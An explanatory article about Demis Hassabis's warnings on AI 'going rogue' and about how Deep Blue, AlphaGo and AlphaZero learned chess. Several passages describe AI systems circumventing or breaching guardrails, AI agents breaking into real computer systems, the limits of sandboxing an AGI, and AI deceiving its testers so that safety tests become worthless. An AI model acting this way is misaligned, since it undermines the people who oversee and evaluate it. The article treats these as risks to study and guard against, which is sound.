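# Demis Hassabis on AI going rogue, and what chess taught him about AI

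## The video and what Hassabis says in it

Demis Hassabis (born 1976) is a British artificial intelligence researcher. He co-founded DeepMind, the company that became Google's main AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. On 28 August 2026 the chess news site ChessBase posted a 15-minute video in which he explains why he worries about AI "going rogue" and describes how a program from his laboratory learned to play chess better than any human. His words match those in a much longer interview he gave to the video journalist Cleo Abram in about March 2026.

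At 13, Hassabis had an Elo rating of 2300, according to *The Demis I know* (Friedel, 2024). (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them.) This was master level and only 35 points behind Judit Polgár, the Hungarian prodigy. He captained several English junior teams. At 12, he was second in the world for his age, according to *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023). At 17, he programmed Theme Park, a best-selling computer game. He then turned down a games company's job offer, reportedly worth a million dollars, to go to university, and later took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

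In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as Gizmodo recounts. McDowell (2026) quotes the company's two-step business plan from a talk at Stanford: "Solve intelligence", then "Use it to solve everything else." Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team, to form Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). A year and a half later, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received half of the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins.

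Hassabis changed jobs three weeks before the ChessBase post. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to staff that Google published on 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced his appointment as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the laboratory as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, points out that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive. Nolan reports the change in the context of a delayed flagship model and a series of senior departures. Hassabis gave his staff a different reason, saying he felt that AGI was "close at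 hand" and wanted time for "the big picture".

Hassabis uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, unlike a program such as AlphaFold, which does one thing.

### Where the video comes from

Frederic Friedel, the ChessBase co-founder who wrote the post (ChessBase, 2026), has known Hassabis since the mid-1990s, when they met at a London dinner with Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. He writes as an admirer. The post introduces Hassabis as "head of Google AI research", which was already out of date, but the biographical note at the end gives his Alphabet title correctly.

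Friedel does not name the video's maker or give a date for the recording, so the link to Abram's interview, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, rests on matching wording. Friedel quotes the start of Hassabis's warning and his account of watching a chess program improve between morning and dinner time, and both passages appear almost word for word in the interview. The interview also includes Hassabis's complaint, which Friedel paraphrases, that a champion chess computer could not even play tic-tac-toe.

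Hassabis gave the interview in or near March 2026. In it, Abram brings up a game of Go, the East Asian board game, that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol on 10 March 2016, and Hassabis replies that it was "almost exactly 10 years ago". Abram still introduces him as chief executive. Hassabis's warning was a forecast, made before that summer's news of AI agents breaking into real computer systems, though someone who came across the video at the end of August could easily hear it as a comment on that news. He did speak about those incidents later, calling them "early warning shots" at a Dublin summit in October, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

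The ChessBase post confirms that the short video includes Hassabis's worries about bad actors and AI going rogue, as well as the chess story. His time horizon, account of guardrails and remarks on deepfakes come from the full interview and may not be in the 15-minute version.

Hassabis says that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess in the 1990s, was not "proper AI", because the intelligence lay in the grandmasters and programmers who worked out the rules it followed. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and trained on its own games through 16 or 17 generations. In a single day, it went from making random moves to playing better than the world champion.

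### Two worries

Most of the interview is hopeful, with talk of new medicines, fusion power and travel to the stars within fifty years. The warning takes up a little over four minutes of the interview, which runs for more than an hour, and it follows a question about war. Abram reminds Hassabis of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the war game StarCraft II, and of footage in which its engineers cheer as it crushes human players. She asks what if that were real, and what he would like governments to use AI for. He names public health, education and energy grids. Then he says that these are "dual-purpose technologies", and that overall there are two things to worry about.

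One risk is that "bad actors", from individuals up to nation states, could take systems built for curing diseases or finding new materials and use them to cause harm, which is usually called misuse. Hassabis adds that this might happen "inadvertently or intentionally", which is somewhat broader than the usual meaning. His wording would cover an official who causes harm by deploying a system carelessly as well as a terrorist who does it on purpose.

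The other is "the AI itself going rogue or going off the rails". He does not define either phrase. The plainest reading is an AI that acts outside the goals and limits that people gave it. Researchers more often speak of misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The terms overlap, but an AI that faithfully pursues a badly written goal is misaligned even if it breaks no limit that anyone set, whereas "rogue" implies that it has broken one. To many people, "rogue" also implies that the AI has a will of its own, so its use is disputed. "Off the rails" is more neutral because it does not imply intent.

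Progress on misuse is not automatically progress on misalignment, or the reverse. If everyone who used AI were competent and well-meaning, misuse would disappear, but misalignment would remain, because a system can depart from what its users want however good their intentions are. If every AI did exactly what its user asked, misalignment would largely disappear, but misuse would if anything get worse, because AI would reliably do what bad actors asked too. Hassabis does not go into this, and nearly everything he says next concerns the AI itself.

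### Agents, and the next two to four years

Hassabis's concern is increased by the arrival of agents, by which he means systems "capable of completing entire tasks on their own". A chatbot produces text, and a person reads it and decides what to do. An agent asked to book a trip or repair a program takes the steps itself, using software tools to search, write files, run code, send messages and make payments. Hassabis wants such systems "because they'll be very useful", but he sees that they will be "increasingly capable and autonomous", which makes them both more useful and harder to control.

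He doesn't take the reasoning further, but the missing step is easy to fill in. A person who acts on a chatbot's answer can first reject a foolish or dangerous suggestion, whereas an agent may have already acted on its mistake by the time anyone looks. The more steps an agent takes between human checks, the further it can go in the wrong direction, and people hand work to agents largely so that they can check less.

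Hassabis says of the timing, "That's not today's systems, but maybe in the next two, three, four years", which from March 2026 means 2028 to 2030. An edited transcript of Abram's interview omits this sentence but keeps his comment that one might call these worries medium-term, "even though three or four years is not really medium-term". The dates fit his expectations for AGI. In May 2026 he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he still broadly expected it around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility, and that the coming agents should serve as a stress test for the far more powerful systems to follow. He thus expects AI to become capable of seriously going off the rails in the run-up to AGI. He links the two himself, saying these will be the biggest issues "if we're going to get through the AGI moment" well.

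Hassabis's spoken remark "not today's systems" could mean either that the AI of early 2026 did not escape its limits at all, or that when it did, it caused little harm because it was still too weak. A single agent breaking into a real system would refute the first claim but not the second.

### What the guardrails would have to do

Hassabis's remedy is guardrails, a loose term for the training, rules and technical barriers that should keep an AI within its limits. He presents them as a job for the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and he counts his own among them.

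Hassabis says AI systems must have the right goals. They should do "exactly what they've been told to do", and people must have specified their goals "clearly enough". The second requirement matters more, because instructions leave things out and an AI that follows them exactly can still go wrong. A manager who asks an employee to cut costs does not need to add that fraud is forbidden. With an AI system, somebody has to convey what the instruction leaves unstated, either by writing it down or by training the system to infer it.

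Hassabis says the limits should also hold, with "no way of them circumventing that or accidentally breaching those guardrails". These two kinds of failure call for different engineering. A system circumvents a limit by finding a way around it, whereas in an accidental breach it crosses the limit without detecting it, perhaps because nobody marked the limit or because the designers didn't foresee the situation. Marking limits more clearly might prevent accidental breaches but would not prevent circumvention.

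Hassabis asks for both well-specified goals and solid barriers. Both are needed because a system could pursue a well-specified goal by a forbidden route, or cause harm without crossing any barrier. His "no way" standard is demanding because it rules out even rare failures in systems that may carry out enormous numbers of tasks. He calls it "an incredibly hard technical challenge" because of how powerful, smart and capable the systems will eventually become. A barrier that stops a weak system may not stop a much stronger one, so the work is never quite finished. He does not say how to meet the standard, or whether anyone can.

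### Why he ranks this above deepfakes

Abram then asks which fears about AI people should take more seriously over the next thirty years, and which less. Hassabis answers that the average person isn't worrying enough about the two dangers he has just described, and neither are "some of the experts and the scientists in the field". He offers no survey or example, so this is an insider's impression. It is still an unusual claim from the head of a large AI company, since companies more often complain that the public is too nervous about their products.

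Hassabis groups deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound, with misinformation as "immediate term worries". Google's image and video generators add a digital watermark called SynthID to their output so that software can later identify it as artificial. He would like every company that makes such generators to build in something similar. But he says the problem is much less serious than that of keeping very capable systems within guardrails.

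He asserts this ranking more than he argues for it, but the interview suggests two grounds. The first is scale. He regards AGI as perhaps the most transformative technology in human history, and losing control of it could have wider effects than any forgery. The second is that remedies for deepfakes are further along. A partial technical fix exists for fake images, and although it covers only the companies that adopt it, companies and governments know how to close that gap if they choose to. He can point only to the need for "a lot more research" on guardrails for AGI. Someone who has lost money or reputation to a deepfake may reasonably give more weight to a present harm than to a forecast one. His claim is about which problem gets too little attention, so it is compatible with deepfakes being harmful.

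Hassabis would like the leading labs to cooperate on safety across borders, together with universities and the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Earlier in the conversation, he says he would have preferred the best scientists to work together from the start in "a kind of CERN-like effort", making sure they understood each step before taking the next. CERN is the European physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. He says this approach might have taken ten or twenty years longer, but people could have benefited from narrow systems like AlphaFold in the meantime.

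Instead, he says, everyone is locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", on top of the rivalry between the United States and China. He also sees advantages in the race. Progress is faster, and the public gets used to AI in steps, with access to systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories. He also thinks that no company can fully understand its systems until millions of people have tried them, however good its own testing. That is a sound argument for releasing a chatbot early, but it is more awkward for agents, because if the flaws appear only in use, some of the breaches he wants to rule out will happen in the real world before anyone knows to prevent them.

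## From Deep Blue to AlphaZero: how computers learned chess

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that Hassabis dismisses as not "proper AI", beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, after losing their first match 4–2 in Philadelphia the year before. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion under tournament rules, and it did so mostly by calculating. It examined about 200 million positions a second and had 480 custom chess chips, which Hsu (1999) credits with most of its computing power in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*.

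Even at that speed, no computer can follow every line of a chess game to its end. If each position offers 35 legal moves, looking two moves ahead for each side already means 1.5 million lines of play. A program therefore stops at some depth and estimates which side stands better. Programs like Deep Blue make this estimate with an evaluation function, a sum of features chosen by people, each multiplied by a weight. An extra pawn raises the score, a pair of bishops raises it a little, and an exposed king lowers it. The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side will play its best move, until it has a value for every move it could play now. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work by letting the program skip the remaining replies to a move once it finds one that refutes it.

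Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, list several reasons for its success. Most involve speed and search, such as the chips, the use of hundreds of them in parallel, and deeper searches along critical lines. The others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, drew on human chess knowledge.

### Where Deep Blue's intelligence lay

Hassabis was an undergraduate at the time, and Deep Blue left him dissatisfied. He tells Abram that its makers "solved the problem of chess and then implemented the solution". In a 2017 talk at Google that ChessBase (2017) summarises, Kasparov told Hassabis that Deep Blue was as intelligent as an alarm clock. Hassabis's objection there was more practical. He said that to build a system by hand, people must understand a skill clearly enough to write it down, and they do many things without knowing how.

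Hassabis is right that Deep Blue could not even play tic-tac-toe, but its method could be applied to other games, as he had shown himself when he was about 12. He told Sadler and Regan (2019), in *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, that he learned about alpha-beta search and evaluation functions from a book on computer chess and used them to make his home computer play Othello. The program beat his younger brother, who was about six. A programmer could have adapted the same ideas to tic-tac-toe in an afternoon, but Deep Blue could not have made that change itself.

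His other claim, that the intelligence was all in people's minds, goes too far. None of the people who worked on Deep Blue could play as well as Kasparov, so its winning moves can't simply have been theirs. They gave it a rough judgement of positions, and the search turned that judgement into much stronger play. AlphaZero also uses search in this way, but it improves the judgement too.

### AlphaGo and move 37

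Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go. The game has about 10^170 possible positions and roughly 250 moves to consider at each turn, and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. Strong players often can't explain their moves. Hassabis says a Go master will say a move "felt right", while a chess player would give the calculation.

DeepMind trained a neural network to learn the judgement from examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters, and training changes them to improve the outputs. AlphaGo's first network learned to predict what a strong human would play. Hassabis told Sadler and Regan that by late 2014, after about six months' work, it predicted a professional's move correctly 55% of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it was trained on 30 million positions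 from expert games. DeepMind then improved the system through self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and trains on the results, and added a second network to estimate the chance of winning. Silver and his colleagues (2016) reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1.

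AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge early in the game, which Go teachers tell their pupils not to do. Hassabis recalls that some of the professional players commentating thought there had been a mistake, but more than 100 moves later the stone was in the right place to decide the game. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative." The program had started by learning from human moves and found a strong one that experts had learned to avoid.

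AlphaGo's developers knew that in some complicated fights it evaluated lost positions as winning. They called these errors "delusions" and could not fix them in time. Their tests suggested that such a position would come up in about one game in five, so they expected to win 4–1. AlphaGo lost only the fourth game, in which Lee found an unexpected move that set off one of these errors. Hassabis had also worried before the match that AlphaGo might have become good at beating itself without being equally good against other opponents, because the team had measured its progress against its own earlier versions.

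AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program started from random play, used one network instead of two, and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college.

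### How AlphaZero chooses a move

It was unclear whether this would work in chess. People had been improving chess programs for decades, and in early 2016 Hassabis asked Campbell, the Deep Blue engineer, whether it was possible to do any better. Neither knew, Hassabis writes in *Far from being just a game*, his introduction to a book about AlphaZero. The answer came in December 2017, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Hassabis is the last of the paper's 13 authors.

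AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position and estimates how likely each possible move is to be worth playing, as a set of probabilities, and the expected result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a certain win. In the paper's notation, this is (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p the move probabilities and v the expected result. The position is encoded as 119 grids, each the size of a chessboard, which record where the pieces stood over the last eight positions and other information such as the right to castle. The move probabilities cover 4,672 ways of moving a piece, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

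A method called Monte Carlo tree search then improves on these first guesses. The program runs hundreds of simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves the program has already explored until it reaches a new position. The network computes p and v for that position, and the program updates the running average for each move along the line with the new v. (Older programs of this kind finished each simulation by playing random moves to the end of the game, hence the name.) In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds.

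At every step within a simulation, the program has to choose which move to follow. It picks the one with the highest value of:

score = Q + C × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried this move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. C sets how much weight goes to exploring. The first part of the formula favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but few simulations have tried, so it shrinks as n grows.

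*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, gives the rule with its constants. There, results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and C starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly as N grows. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses the same rule but starts C at 2.5 because its results cover a wider range.

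For example, suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three candidate moves. Then √N is 10 and C is about 1.255.

| Move | Network's probability (P) | Simulations so far (n) | Average result (Q) | Exploration part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture a piece | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.106 | 0.626 |
| Bring out a bishop | 0.30 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.145 | 0.695 |
| Sacrifice a knight | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.209 | 0.709 |

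The knight sacrifice has the lowest average, and the network gave it the lowest probability, but it has the highest score because the search has tried it only five times. The next simulation therefore follows the sacrifice. If the network rates the new position at 0.80, the average for the sacrifice rises from 0.50 to 0.55, its score becomes 0.730, and the search tries it again. If the network rates the position at 0.20, the average falls to 0.45 and the score to 0.630, and the search tries the bishop move next. This is how AlphaZero can end up choosing a move that the network first rated as unlikely, while spending little time on the hundreds of sacrifices that lose.

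In a match, AlphaZero runs its simulations and then plays the move it tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the best average result, because a good average over five simulations could be luck, while AlphaZero only tries a move hundreds of times if it keeps doing well.

Averaging also suits a neural network, which sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search always takes the best or worst value, so it can carry a single bad error back to the current move. Silver and colleagues suggest that errors tend to cancel out when a program averages over many positions. They think that explains why this kind of search worked so well here after doing poorly in earlier chess programs.

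### How AlphaZero learned

The network starts with random parameters, so at first its advice is worthless and the games are close to random. But they do end, and the rules determine who has won. For each position in a finished game, the program stores the share of simulations that each move received, called π, and the final result, z. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

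loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network expected 0.1 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. If it had expected 0.3, the error would have been 0.49. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's choices. In the example above, the network gave the three moves 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the first 100 simulations went 70, 25 and 5. The second term is then 0.774. It would fall to its lowest possible value, 0.746, if the network had given 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The third term discourages very large parameters (θ stands for all of them, and c is a small constant).

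The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess because it looks ahead. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves the first guess, which gives the next search a better starting point. Deep Blue's search also made its evaluation more useful, but only a person could add what the search found to the evaluation.

Hassabis says AlphaZero started with only the rules, which is almost exactly right. The program used its perfect knowledge of the rules to work out every position in its search and to recognise the end of a game. Its designers did not build in piece values, such as a queen being worth more than a pawn. They did choose a network that matches the grid of the board, base the amount of random noise that makes the program try new moves on the number of legal moves in a typical position, and declare overlong games drawn.

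AlphaZero needed a great deal of computing power. Google used 5,000 of its AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and 64 newer ones (16 in the later version of the paper) to train the network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second, and overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program, after four hours.

The same procedure learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. So Hassabis's complaint about Deep Blue also applies to the trained AlphaZero, because the chess version can't play tic-tac-toe either. The learning procedure, however, is general. Someone would still have to supply the rules of tic-tac-toe, but nobody would have to work out how to play it well.

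### Two matches against Stockfish

In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100, drew 72 and lost none. It played white in 25 of its wins. It searched far more selectively than its opponent, examining 80,000 positions a second against 70 million.

The result impressed chess programmers, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki, people criticised the playing conditions and AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves to spend on hard ones. Stockfish ran 64 parallel search processes but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, so it risked having to analyse them again. It was also the 2016 champion version, by then a year old. The hardware is hard to compare because Stockfish could not use chips like the four TPUs that AlphaZero ran on. DeepMind published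 only ten of the games.

A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a rematch that answered most of these points. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against the latest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, a library of prepared first moves. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which partly answers the hardware objection, though the two kinds of machine remain difficult to compare.

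AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, counting a draw as half a point, and 57% in the second, which was fairer. Those scores correspond to Elo leads of about 100 and 52 points. These leads should be read with some caution, because so many top-level chess games end in draws that Elo differences come out small. AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program, but by less than the first headlines implied.

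### Hassabis's account against the papers

Hassabis says in the video that each of AlphaZero's 16 or 17 generations plays 100,000 games against itself. Those games train the next version, which then plays the old one to test whether the new one is significantly better.

The papers describe a different process. Seventeen generations of 100,000 games make 1.7 million games, but AlphaZero played 44 million. It had no generations in this sense, because Silver and colleagues continually updated a single network. AlphaGo Zero did test versions against each other. A new network had to win 55% of its games against the best one so far before it could take over generating games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this test as the only difference between the two programs' self-play.

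Hassabis may have been combining details of the two programs, or describing an early experiment. He first mentions the 17 versions when talking about Go, and only later extends the figure to chess. In 2018 he wrote of "several million games", which is closer to the published number but still too low. The simplification does little harm for a general audience, because the program learned from its own games and better play produced better training material.

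His timetable for a single day holds up better. He says he watched a run in which the program played randomly in the morning, was still just about within his reach at lunchtime, was better than all grandmasters by tea, and was better than the world champion by dinner. The human world champion is a grandmaster, so he may have meant the champion program. In the published run, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. Had that run started at nine in the morning, AlphaZero would have been far too strong for Hassabis by one o'clock. Presumably either the run he saw was slower or he remembers the stages as further apart than they were, but in both cases it took less than a day.

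AlphaZero took longer to learn Go. In 2017 Silver and colleagues reported that after 8 hours of training it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, but the 2018 paper gives 30 hours for this and 13 days for the whole training run.

### What a 2300 player could expect

The Elo formula shows how quickly a program's progress would have put it out of reach of a player rated 2300, as Hassabis was at 13. The player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is:

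expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400))

where d is the program's rating minus the player's. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from AlphaZero's training record.

| Program's rating | Points a 2300 player could expect from 100 games |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 91 |
| 2300 | 50 |
| 2400 | 36 |
| 2700 | 9 |
| 2851 (Kasparov's highest) | 4 |
| 3100 | 1 |
| 3400 | 0.2 |

"Just about compete" fits a program rated around 2400, against which our player still scores 36 points in 100 games. Against a program rated 300 points higher, he scores 9. Against one rated 3400, roughly the level of Stockfish when AlphaZero met it, he could expect one draw in about 280 games. The formula is less reliable for such large rating gaps, partly because programs get their ratings by playing other programs, but the general pattern is right. A program that gains rating points at a steady rate is a worthy opponent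 for any particular human for only a short time, which explains why the change felt so abrupt to someone watching.

(The 2017 paper prints the formula with the mathematical constant e, about 2.718, in place of the 10. That version would give the 2300 player 27 points against a 2700 program instead of 9.)

### Are all modern chess engines based on AlphaZero?

Several neural network chess programs came before AlphaZero, although ChessBase calls it "the first neural network program on which all modern chess engines are based". Silver and colleagues themselves describe these predecessors. NeuroChess, from the 1990s, won 13% of its games against a standard program of the day. Giraffe, which Matthew Lai wrote as a student in 2015 before co-authoring the AlphaZero paper, trained by self-play and reached the level of an international master. DeepChess played like a strong grandmaster. All three combined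 a learned evaluation with alpha-beta search, and none could match the best handwritten programs, which were much faster.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so in 2018 volunteers began to build an open copy, Leela Chess Zero, from the published description. They ran the self-play games on their own computers, and Leela became one of the strongest chess engines in the world.

Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search when its developers added a neural network called NNUE in 2020. Yu Nasu had invented the design for shogi programs two years earlier. The network is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and it saves time by recalculating only what a move has changed. The first networks learned from Stockfish's own evaluations, and later ones also used positions from Leela's games, so AlphaZero had some influence on Stockfish through Leela. In 2024 the developers removed the last of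 the handwritten evaluation.

Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, now combines a search like Deep Blue's with an evaluation of positions learned from data. AlphaZero showed how good a learned evaluation could be, but it is too strong to say that Stockfish is "based on" AlphaZero.

### What human players have learned

Hassabis told Sadler and Regan that people can learn only certain things from a stronger machine. Traditional engines win because they calculate more lines and don't blunder, and humans can't gain that ability by studying their games. AlphaZero's advantages seemed to him partly strategic, and people can adopt strategies.

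Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, studied thousands of AlphaZero's games. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), quotes Sadler comparing the experience to finding "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". He says its pieces swarm around the enemy king and it gives up material early for an advantage that may take a long time to appear. Kasparov was pleased that it played a dynamic style like his own. These favorable comments come from a company announcement, but anyone can check the games, since DeepMind released 210 of them with the 2018 paper.

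AlphaZero also confirmed much of what people had learned about chess over centuries. It found all 12 of the most popular human openings by itself and played each of them often during training.

In a study published in PNAS in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues, including Hassabis, tested whether grandmasters could learn something new from AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas, and kept those that another network could learn and that human games seemed to lack. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles built on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better the second time. The evidence is modest, because there were so few players and the study couldn't rule out the effect of ordinary practice, but it suggests that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero learned.

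Kasparov also sees a danger in learning from machines. In his talk with Hassabis, he complained that when he asks young players why a move is wrong, they reply that the machine said so. He thinks Magnus Carlsen did so well partly because he used the computer as a calculator, to check his own understanding of a position.

### Why chatbots were slow to learn chess

General language models, such as Google's Gemini, learn mainly from text, including a great many chess games and books. In December 2025, Hassabis said of these models on Google DeepMind's podcast, "They can't really play decent games of chess yet, which is surprising." Models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis called this unevenness "jagged" intelligence and thought the models did not yet reliably use their thinking time to check their own answers.

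That was a year ago, and AI companies have replaced their models several times since, so the remark is a poor guide to how well models play in late 2026. A model with access to a computer can run Stockfish and play superb chess without understanding any of it, so a fair test has to make the model play unaided. The test must also settle what happens after an illegal move. Some researchers test language models' understanding of chess with questions about positions instead of games, as in *ChessQA* (2025).

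Hassabis thinks today's language models are at the AlphaGo stage, because they start from what humans have written. He thinks they next need a dependable way to search and plan on top of that knowledge, as AlphaGo had. An equivalent of AlphaZero, which would discover knowledge for itself, might come only after that.

Chess made this unusually easy, because AlphaZero could use the rules to work out the exact result of any move and who had won. DeepMind's MuZero had to learn its own model of each game. In Go this made little difference, and MuZero kept playing better when given far more time to search than it had in training. In Atari video games, the benefit of searching levelled off at around 100 simulations. Its developers thought this may have been because the learned model was less accurate there.

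## How Hassabis's worry took shape, 2010 to early 2026

Hassabis has warned about AI in public for more than a decade. Until 2022, his warnings were mostly about what people might do with it, and in the early years he said the danger was decades away. His worry that AI agents could slip out of control within a few years is more recent.

### From the founding to 2022

Few researchers took AGI seriously when DeepMind began in 2010. In *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a set of quotations from the company's own podcast, Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg remembers people in the field rolling their eyes and walking away from the idea. Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the founders had foreseen from the start that bad actors could turn such a useful technology to harmful ends, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

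As a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, Hassabis got Google to promise that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes, according to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME. He also began setting up an ethics board inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI, but he did not think it was urgent. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said with a laugh, in an interview that 9to5Google quoted after the sale.

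By 2015 Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking were warning about AI, and journalists asked Hassabis to respond. He told the BBC in *Google's Demis Hassabis* (2015) that their concerns were valid and that people should debate them "now, decades before" anyone built a system powerful enough to worry about, so that there would be time to have the answers ready. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) also asked readers of *General Purpose Learning Machines* to think very seriously about safety and ethics.

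In 2018 he told an audience at University College London that the outcome would depend "on how we as a society decide to deploy it" (*DeepMind boss admits risks of AI*, The Jakarta Post, 2018). That is reasonable to say about a tool, but it doesn't cover a system that does harm even though everyone using it means well, which is half of what worries him in the video.

He gave much the same answer in March 2022. Hannah Fry, the mathematician who presents DeepMind's podcast, asked what he worried about at night, and he said it was what humans would do with AI on the way to AGI. He didn't mention AI going rogue. But he had described the problem behind it a few minutes earlier, when Fry asked whether an AI could have a moral compass. He said that any goal people give a system is an incentive, and that as the system becomes more general, its goals become something like a set of values. Its designers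 then have to decide what to disallow and how the system should weigh side effects. If its purpose is to keep humans happy, they also have to decide which humans, and what happiness means. In the video he asks for clearly specified goals but says less about why they are hard to write.

He also told Fry that when systems entered a "gray zone" close to AGI, the best thing might be to pause work on their performance. Researchers could then analyse them in minute detail, and perhaps prove mathematically what they could and could not do. He wanted the world's greatest scientists to join in, "Avengers assembled", and had told the mathematician Terence Tao that this problem was more pressing than Tao's own.

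A reader who commented on the podcast excerpts pointed out that the signs Hassabis had said he would watch for, such as an AI producing a new scientific theory that holds up, might come only just before AGI, or not before it at all. The reader also asked why the work should wait for those signs if it was important enough to take Tao away from mathematics.

### Two worries instead of one

Hassabis sharpened his tone in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told Perrigo, reversing an old Facebook motto. His earlier statements had been about the duties of developers in general, but now he was saying that some of them were careless, comparing them to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". The interview became a TIME profile, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging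 Caution*, published in January 2023. By then, researchers building an AI to design new drugs had demonstrated the danger by showing that people could easily repurpose it to make deadly chemicals.

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of two of DeepMind's main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed it too. Hassabis was now on record that AI could lead to human extinction, but the statement doesn't specify whether people or the AI itself would bring it about, so it is hard to tell which he had in mind.

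Hassabis had his two-part list by 2024, when he returned to the podcast and told Fry that there were two cases to worry about, human misuse and the AI going off the rails as it approached AGI, and that they needed different solutions. He admitted that nobody knew how to contain an AGI. Ordinary security and sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off environment) would be enough for intermediate systems but not for one smarter than the people guarding it. He hoped that by the time such a system existed, researchers would have better ideas and AI tools to help them monitor it. He put deception first among the dangerous abilities to test for, because a system that can deceive its testers can make the other test results worthless.

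He has kept to that list since. In 2025 and early 2026 the changes were in how he described its second half.

### Agents and self-improvement

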